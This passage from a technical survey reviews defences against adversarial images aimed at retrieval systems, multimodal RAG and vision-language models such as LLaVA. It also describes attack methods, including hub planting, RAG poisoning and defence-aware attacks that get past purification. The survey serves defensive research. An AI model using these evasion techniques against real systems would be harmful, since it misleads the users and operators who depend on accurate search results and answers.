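- **Comparing an image with altered copies of itself** worked at first. On ImageBind, the average cosine was 0.88 for clean images and 0.37 for illusions. The JPEG-aware illusions reached 0.78, which overlaps with the clean range, although their design did not target this check.
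- **Certified robustness** requires a distance within which two inputs should mean the same thing. No such distance exists for pixels, since changes of equal size can leave a picture's meaning intact or turn it into a different picture.
- **Adversarial training** would probably blur distinctions that some applications need.

Transformations are similarly weak against hubs. In the 2024 tests, common transformations lowered clean retrieval accuracy by an average of 14.1%, and a hub designed to withstand them still ranked first for 24.6% of queries on ImageBind.

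### Cleaning items before indexing

In *Breaking the Illusion*, Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025) clean the image with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative model that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Rebuilding tends to remove the attacker's fine pixel pattern. The defence adds random noise to the code, rebuilds ten versions of the image, runs the application on each and returns the most common answer.

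The team tested the consensus defence on published ImageBind illusions, using an image generator as the application and a classifier to label its output. The attacker's target appeared in 62% of the generated images without the defence and in none with it. The share of images with the right label rose from 0% to 43%, about the same as for clean images without a defence. JPEG compression also cut the attacker's success to 0% in this test, so the advantage of consensus is in recovering the original content. JPEG recovered the right label for 25% of images, and a single VAE reconstruction did so for 22%.

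Akbarian and colleagues also let the attacker optimise through the VAE. After 3,000 steps, most images had a cosine similarity to the target below 0.19, compared with an average of 0.52 for successful attacks on the undefended system. The team says the VAE disrupts the gradients, so an attacker who used BPDA and EoT, the remedies from the previous section, might do better.

A search index needs one embedding per item, so a vote between answers can't be applied directly. An operator could store the average embedding of the ten reconstructions, but would have to test that first. The VAE took 0.3 seconds per image, compared with 18 seconds for an image generation pipeline, but processing a million images at that rate would take about three and a half days on one machine.

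Patel, Allie and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Language Models via Tensor Decomposition*, address a different attack, which hides an image from search by lowering its similarity to its own caption. They filter the activations inside CLIP's image encoder. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions, and a low-rank decomposition approximates it by combining a few simple patterns. The team assumes that an attack adds mostly fine, irregular detail, which this approximation discards. Each filtered layer passes on

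αT + (1 − α)T̂

where T is the original tensor and T̂ its approximation. The best results came from low ranks and an α of 0.1 to 0.3, which keeps little of the original.

The defence was tested on ViT-B/32 under PGD-10 at 8/255, with an attacker apparently unaware of it. Recall@1, the share of queries with the right match in first place, rose from 7.5% to 19.8% on Flickr30K and from 3.8% to 11.9% on MS COCO, so about four out of five Flickr30K searches still failed. Patel and colleagues describe the overhead as minimal, but the 22% they cite is for filtering one layer, which reached a Recall@1 of only about 10.7% on Flickr30K. Reaching 19.8% required filtering five layers, which made encoding almost four times as slow.

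### Scanning for hubs

Instead of cleaning every item, an operator can look for items that behave like hubs. Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, present an open-source scanner from Cisco. It runs thousands of sample queries, counts how often each item appears in the top 20 and flags items far above the median. It also measures how widely an item's queries are spread over topics:

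spread = −Σ p_c log p_c / log C

where p_c is the share of the item's appearances that come from query cluster c, and C is the number of clusters. The spread is 0 if all the queries come from one cluster and 1 if they come equally from all of them. Hubs aimed at everyone scored 0.92, and hubs aimed at one topic scored 0.06.

The team hid ten hubs among about 5,000 CLIP ViT-B/32 image embeddings. The scanner's ten highest-scoring items included nine of the hubs, and its top twenty included all ten. The hubs were not designed to evade the scanner. They were also optimised directly as embeddings, with no pixel budget, so hubs made from real images may be weaker and stand out less.

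In another test, 15 harmless hubs took all ten places on the review list, and the scanner missed all ten topic-specific hubs. Scanning with queries from the target topic found every one.

Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, check documents before they enter the index. Their gate counts how many of 5,571 reference queries would return a new document in their top ten results, and holds the document back if the count reaches about four. This threshold flags 1% of ordinary documents. In tests on text, the gate caught every hub aimed at all queries and at least 92.5% of effective topic-specific hubs.

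Separate thresholds for each topic added nothing here, which seems to contradict Cisco's result. The results probably differ because the two systems raise alarms differently. Cisco's topic-specific hubs scored high, but even higher-scoring hubs displaced them from a short review list, whereas a threshold flags every item above it. Pathak and Sharma still found that hubs in small, isolated topics could escape detection. Their gate also flagged 86% of natural hubs, so someone has to review these or check where they came from.

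### Attacks without a hub

Two months later, in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) defeated their own gate by placing ten documents around one target query. Each document looked ordinary by itself, but together they filled all ten places in the results. These attacks look like a genuine upload on a niche topic, so the strongest classifier given only the documents and reference queries caught 4.2% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate. A detector that also used the demand for each query, which is visible only once people search, caught all of them at the same false-alarm rate. An attacker might weaken this signal by choosing a rarely asked question.

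Images allow similar attacks on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers questions using retrieved records. In *FAIRP*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2026) added three altered images per question to a collection of 481,782 records. The attack moved each image's embedding towards the question's embedding while limiting visible changes and preserving the caption the system would generate. On average, it turned 77.6% of previously correct answers into wrong ones. The attacker knew the weights of the retriever's image encoder and of the captioning model.

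Checking that each image fits its caption doesn't stop this attack, because the captions are accurate even though the records are irrelevant to the question. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) likewise reports that its attack withstood image-text consistency checks and filters based on clustering. Rewording the user's question helps little, since 84.4% of *FAIRP*'s successful attacks on individual questions still worked afterwards.

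*Vis-Poison* (2026) edits a visible detail in a relevant picture instead of adding noise. The edited image is probably as stable under noise as a genuine one, so a gate that measures drift would miss it. The operator has to check the image's content against other sources.

### What an adaptive defence should watch

The number of unrelated queries that retrieve an item is a better sign of an attack than most of the signals used to protect classifiers. An attacker can try to remove side effects, such as the shift in an image's embedding when noise is added. But an adversarial hub is designed to match many unrelated queries, so lowering that number means reaching fewer users. Narrower attacks can still do serious harm, so an operator needs several signals.

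| Signal | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of queries an item answers | Hubs aimed at everyone | Natural hubs also score high |
| Spread of those queries over topics | Hubs aimed at everyone | Topic-specific hubs score low |
| Share of one topic's queries | Topic-specific hubs | Needs enough queries on every topic |
| Change under mild transformations | Altered pixels | Attackers can allow for the transformations |
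| New items crowding around a popular query | Coordinated uploads | Visible only after people search |

The system could hold back a new item that appears in results for many unrelated topics, and lower the rank of one that suddenly dominates a single topic until someone has reviewed it. For a popular query, it could limit how many results come from recent uploads or from one source. The operator should add recent real queries to the reference set, because an attacker who knows a fixed set can design an item to match queries the set doesn't cover. To test the defence, the operator should give an attacker the reference queries and thresholds, allow several uploads, and count how many user searches return a planted item.

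## Protecting models that write text about images

Models such as LLaVA turn a picture into text in three stages. An image encoder, often CLIP's, cuts the picture into patches and computes a feature vector h for each one. A projection M, a small trained network, converts these vectors into the form in which a language model represents words. The language model then writes an answer from the question and the converted vectors:

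image → h₁, …, hₙ → M(h₁), …, M(hₙ) → text

LLaVA-1.5's encoder divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and produces 576 vectors, one per patch. The language model gets all its information about the image from these vectors, and an attacker who controls them doesn't need access to anything else.

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, tested this in August 2026 on four open models. They computed the image changes using only the image encoder, which holds between 1.6% and 18% of each model's parameters. The models misdescribed at least 93% of the altered images. Making a model describe a particular unrelated picture was much harder, and succeeded about 2% to 47% of the time depending on the model. The smallest budget they tested was 0.05, or about 13/255, so these results are weak evidence about attacks at 1/255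 or 4/255.

Such an attack doesn't use the question, the projection or the language model, so it can carry over to every system that uses the same encoder weights. Attacks usually carry over less well to a different encoder. In *PDA*, Xu, Luo and Liu (2026) attacked LLaVA with images prepared on a substitute encoder, and LLaVA's accuracy on questions about pictures fell from 86% to 77%. A direct attack reduced it to 45%.

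Many of the defences for CLIP need changes before they can protect models that write text about images. Like retrieval systems, these models have no fixed list of classes, so prompt tuning and other methods that rely on class probabilities don't apply directly. Methods that correct the embedding also need changes, because LLaVA uses hundreds of patch vectors from the encoder's second-to-last layer instead of CLIP's single final embedding.

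Altered images can also draw harmful text out of a model, but the defences below aim at wrong descriptions and answers.

### Replacing the encoder

The simplest fixed defence replaces CLIP's encoder with an adversarially trained one, such as FARE, and the rest of the system needs no retraining. The next table, from *A Provable Energy-Guided Test-Time Defense* (Mirza, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2026), gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's average score on two captioning and two question-answering datasets under a direct attack at 4/255. The average combines percentage accuracy with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions and can exceed 100.

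| Encoder | Training budget | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | none | 76.2 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 61.6 | 19.4 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 71.2 | 20.4 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 55.2 | 23.6 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 65.0 | 26.3 |

FARE beats TeCoA on both measures at either training budget. It lowers clean accuracy most on tasks that need fine detail. With the stronger FARE encoder, clean accuracy fell from 74.5% to 68.3% on general questions and from 37.1% to 27.6% on TextVQA, where the model has to read words in the picture.

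Other developers train more of the system. Robust-LLaVA (2025) uses larger robust encoders, and Double Visual Defense (2025) uses adversarial training both in the initial image-text training and when the model later learns to follow instructions. In *SmoothShift*, Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026) tested R-LLaVA-G, which the name suggests is a version of Robust-LLaVA, although they cite a different paper for it. At 4/255 it averaged 45.1 on the same four datasets, compared with 16.2 for ordinary LLaVA. But its clean average was lower, at 65.9 compared with 80.7, and its clean accuracy on TextVQA was about half that of ordinary LLaVA. Larger encoders therefore don't seem to remove the trade-off.

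### Lowering the energy of the image

Mirza's method, ET3, adapts to each image by changing its pixels before the encoder processes it. It needs no training. In the standard definition, the energy of an image is

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(sₖ / T)

where sₖ is the image's cosine with text k and T is the temperature. The energy is low when the image matches at least one text well. ET3 takes two gradient steps that lower it, within a limit on the total length of the change. In place of a class list, it uses the roughly 21,000 labels of ImageNet-21k, the full version of ImageNet. The altered picture then goes through LLaVA as usual.

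Mirza and colleagues prove that this transformation succeeds in classification under what they call "reasonable assumptions". The proof doesn't guarantee a correct caption or answer, and it doesn't apply to images that violate the assumptions.

A short calculation shows why some assumption is unavoidable. Suppose an attacked cat photograph has only two possible labels, and let g be the gradient of each label's cosine with respect to the pixels. If the two gradients are at right angles, a small step that lowers the energy changes the lead of "cat" over "dog" in proportion to

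p(cat) · ‖g(cat)‖² − p(dog) · ‖g(dog)‖²

If CLIP gives "dog" 90%, the step helps "cat" only if the gradient for "cat" is more than three times as long as the one for "dog". Otherwise the step strengthens the wrong answer. An image from an ordinary attack may well satisfy this condition, since the attack has already pushed the "dog" score close to a peak, where the gradient is small. An attacker who knows about ET3 can look for an image where the condition fails.

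Mirza and colleagues also ran a defence-aware attack on LLaVA, using BPDA to get past the gradient steps. The table shows average scores at 4/255 on a sample of 200 images.

| Encoder (training budget) | Without ET3 | ET3, unaware attacker | ET3, aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 0.9 | 16.7 | 4.5 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 18.3 | 30.9 | 25.5 |
| FARE (2/255) | 17.6 | 28.9 | 25.0 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 19.7 | 30.9 | 28.6 |
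| FARE (4/255) | 24.1 | 32.8 | 31.0 |

On plain CLIP, almost all the protection disappears. On the robust encoders, about 7 to 9 points of improvement remain, which fits the team's interpretation that ET3 amplifies robustness the encoder already has. The true gain is probably somewhat smaller, because with the stronger FARE encoder, the aware attack left a slightly higher score on one captioning dataset than the unaware attack. Taking the worse result for each image would therefore lower the last column.

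ET3's benefit on plain CLIP is uncertain even against an unaware attacker. In another of Mirza's tests, a single-step version raised LLaVA's score from 1.0 to 42.3. Chen and colleagues measured a smaller rise, from 16.2 to 22.0, and on two newer models, Qwen3.5-4B and InternVL3.5-4B, ET3 changed accuracy at 4/255 by less than 2.5 points. Wang and colleagues found that ET3 slightly lowered LLaVA's caption scores under two attacks at 16/255. Their own defence, Backdoor as Probe, raised those scores by 3.5 and 4.5 points out of 100, but they tested it against an aware attacker only on CLIP classification.

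With the general list of labels, ET3 can strengthen the features of a wrong label. When Mirza's team classified clean images with all 21,000 labels, a FARE encoder often assigned cats and dogs to "pet food". The drop in performance on clean images was still small in captioning and question answering, and the two steps increased LLaVA's running time by only 7.7%, from 594 to 640 milliseconds per image.

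### Moving the picture off the patch grid

SmoothShift, from November 2026, uses no gradients. Chen and colleagues noticed that shifting an attacked image sideways by three pixels, wrapping the pixels that leave one edge around to the other, often restored LLaVA's correct answer. Shifting it by 14 pixels helped much less. Fourteen pixels is the width of one patch, so that shift moves each patch without changing its contents, while a three-pixel shift changes which pixel falls at each place within a patch.

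A rough calculation suggests why shifting an image slightly can weaken an attack. The encoder first multiplies the 588 values in a patch (14 × 14 pixels in three colours) by learned weights and adds the products. An attacker can choose the sign of each change so that all 588 contributions push the sum in the same direction. After a small shift, each change is multiplied by a weight meant for a different pixel. If the signs then agree only by chance, the attack's effect on the sum is typically about √588, or 24, times smaller. Real attacks have to work with many sets of weights at once, so they lose less than this.

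For each image, SmoothShift picks one of three smoothing filters at random and then shifts, rotates or rescales the result. Smoothing averages neighbouring pixels of similar colour, which weakens the fine pattern of the attack. On COCO captions at 4/255, smoothing alone gave a CIDEr score of 65.3, shifting, rotating or rescaling alone gave 94.0, and the two steps together gave 101.9. SmoothShift chooses its settings without measuring anything about the image, so it isn't adaptive in the sense used so far.

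The table gives average scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the four datasets. The attacker prepared the images for the test-time defences on undefended LLaVA.

| Defence | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7 | 25.4 | 16.2 | 6.3 |
| DBD | 80.2 | 28.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| ET3 | 79.8 | 34.0 | 22.0 | 7.0 |
| TTC | 78.4 | 44.9 | 29.1 | 7.0 |
| CSR | 78.8 | 46.2 | 49.3 | 29.7 |
| Frequency compression | 76.0 | 66.0 | 60.7 | 49.1 |
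| AOM | 78.8 | 67.4 | 61.5 | 11.3 |
| SmoothShift | 79.0 | 73.5 | 70.1 | 57.0 |

Results on CLIP classifiers are a poor guide to this ranking. DBD classified over 90% of attacked images correctly on CLIP at 4/255 but barely helps here. This may be because its correction was designed for a single embedding and much of its accuracy on CLIP came from traces of the true label. Frequency compression, a much older and simpler kind of preprocessing, does better than every CLIP defence in the table except AOM, and at 16/255 it beats AOM as well. However, it lowers LLaVA's clean accuracy at reading text from 48.6% to 35.7%, whereas SmoothShift lowers it only to 45.8%.

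SmoothShift also works on newer models. Against perturbations of up to 4/255, it raised accuracy on TextVQA from 4.4% to 56.2% with Qwen3.5-4B and from 18.3% to 67.2% with InternVL3.5-4B. Accuracy on clean images fell by 4.2 and 1.6 points, respectively.

Chen and colleagues tested the defence on TextVQA against an attacker who knew how it worked. The attacker used exact gradients where possible, used a stand-in for one filter, and averaged over random draws of the filters and movements. The attack got past part of the defence, and accuracy generally kept falling as the attacker averaged over more draws, so the measured accuracy is only an upper limit. Accuracy stayed above that of undefended LLaVA, but undefended LLaVA scored only 10.9% at 4/255. The random choice helps a little, because attack images optimised for one shift worked less well when the system used another.

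### Redrawing the picture from its caption

MirrorCheck, by Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, detects attacks without trying to correct them. If an altered photograph of a tank makes a model write "an ambulance", a picture drawn from that caption will show an ambulance and look nothing like the original. The method works as follows:

1. Ask the model under protection to describe the image.
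2. Give the description to an image generator.
3. Embed the original and the new picture with one or more image encoders, and average the cosine similarities.
4. Flag the original if the average is below a threshold.

MirrorCheck responds to its input because its comparison depends on what each image shows. To hinder attackers who know about the defence, it randomly picks a generator from a small collection and encoders from another, and adds new noise to the encoders' weights each time. An attacker then has to find one image that works against many possible combinations.

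Fares and colleagues tested it on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so guessing would give 50%. Detection accuracy was 94% to 99% for BLIP-2, 85% for LLaVA and 67% for MiniGPT-4. Three competing detectors reached 85% for MiniGPT-4. With ten encoders at the lowest noise level, MiniGPT-4's average similarity was 0.58 for clean images and 0.49 for attacked ones, too close for a threshold to separate them reliably. The corresponding averages for BLIP-2 under the same type of attack were 0.67 and 0.40. Any method of this kind is limited because a vague or incomplete caption of a clean image also produces a poor redrawing.

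In the defence-aware test, the attacker knows all the models and tries to produce a chosen caption while keeping the redrawn picture similar to the original. Because a caption consists of separate words, gradients can't pass through it, so the team trained a small network to connect the captioning model to the generator. At a budget of 8/255, detection accuracy rose with the number of encoders and exceeded 98% with seven or more.

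These figures are weak evidence because the test used only ten image-target pairs. Even if a detector catches all ten attacks, its true miss rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The aware attack also seems to have been too weak. Against the same captioning model, MirrorCheck with ten encoders reached about 92% under an ordinary transfer attack. An aware attacker could submit those same images, so detection shouldn't be better in the harder test unless the two tests count clean images differently.

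MirrorCheck is also slow, taking about 15 seconds per image (5 for the generator and 10 for the comparison). Fares and colleagues say that using 10 drawing steps instead of 50 cuts the total to 1.2 seconds, but fewer steps alone wouldn't shorten the comparison. The method suits a system that checks a few important images better than it suits a chatbot.

### Asking the question in several ways

PDA (paraphrase, decomposition and aggregation), from April 2026, varies the text and leaves the picture unchanged. A language model that never sees the picture rewrites the user's question in five ways and splits each version into three simple questions, such as whether an object is present or what colour it is. The protected model answers all 15. The language model then combines each group of three answers into one, and the final answer is the majority of the five results. For captions, a language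 model summarises the answers instead.

PDA needs no access to the model's weights, so it also works with commercial services. It applies the same procedure to clean and attacked images, and its questions depend only on what the user asked. The image affects the defence only through the answers, which PDA combines in the final step.

The table compares accuracy (%) for LLaVA-1.5-7B under PGD at 2/255. VQA-v2 contains general questions about photographs, and ImageNet-D contains computer-generated scenes in which the model must recognise objects.

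| Defence | VQA-v2, clean | VQA-v2, attacked | ImageNet-D, clean | ImageNet-D, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 44.5 | 62.5 | 24.8 |
| TeCoA encoder | 78.7 | 68.9 | 61.3 | 56.9 |
| FARE encoder | 82.8 | 70.3 | 64.0 | 51.1 |
| PDA | 87.1 | 75.4 | 75.8 | 57.0 |

Varying the question helps more than voting. When Xu and colleagues had LLaVA answer the same question several times and took the most common answer, accuracy on attacked VQA-v2 images was only 49%. Randomly changing the picture gave 70% on VQA-v2 and 55% on ImageNet-D, close to PDA's accuracy but without its extra questions. Combining the two methods gave 80% and 67%.

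To simulate an attacker who knew about the defence, Xu's team averaged the attack over random paraphrases, random decompositions, or both. The lowest accuracies were 70% on VQA-v2 and 53% on ImageNet-D, drops of only 5 and 4 points. The attacks are the weak part of this evidence. The team's PGD attack left undefended LLaVA with 39% on VQA-v2 at 8/255, whereas the attack in Mirza's tests reduced it to zero at 4/255. Averaging over both sources of randomness also did less damage on VQA-v2 than averaging over either one, although it should have prepared the attacker best.

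A better test would attack LLaVA's own encoder without using any question, as Zini's team did with other models. If the attack makes the encoder produce features that match an ambulance, simpler questions about the vehicle will consistently get answers about an ambulance, and a vote among them will select the wrong answer. PDA should help most when an attack is tuned to the wording of one question.

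The full method takes 15.5 seconds per image with LLaVA-1.5-13B, compared with 4.5 seconds without it. The fastest variant uses only a vote over the answers to the five paraphrased questions and takes 5.5 seconds. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it raised accuracy under attack from 26.8% to 57.0% on ImageNet-D, but only from 47.2% to 58.4% on VQA-v2.

### Choosing a defence for a captioning or question-answering system

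As with classifiers, an adversarially trained encoder is the best-supported starting point if attackers are likely to study the system, and adding ET3 takes little extra computation. Scores remain low, at about 31 under an aware attack compared with 65 for the same encoder on clean images. SmoothShift is a better choice against images that attackers prepared in bulk on public models, especially when the system has to read small text. It is not yet known whether SmoothShift improves a robust encoder inside LLaVA under an aware attack.

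An operator who uses only a commercial service can't replace its encoder but can still transform images before sending them, or ask further questions. Xu and colleagues sent three commercial models attack images that they had made using LLaVA. PDA raised accuracy on VQA-v2 from 81% to 90% for GPT-5, from 82% to 88% for Claude and from 76% to 86% for Gemini. Some of that gain may be unrelated to the attack, since PDA also improved LLaVA's accuracy on clean ImageNet-D images by 13 points.

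Before comparing defences, the operator should check that the attack brings the undefended model's score close to zero. The test should include images made to attack only the encoder. The operator should ask the model several questions about each image, because a defence that recovers the answer to one question may still leave the model wrong about the rest of the image.
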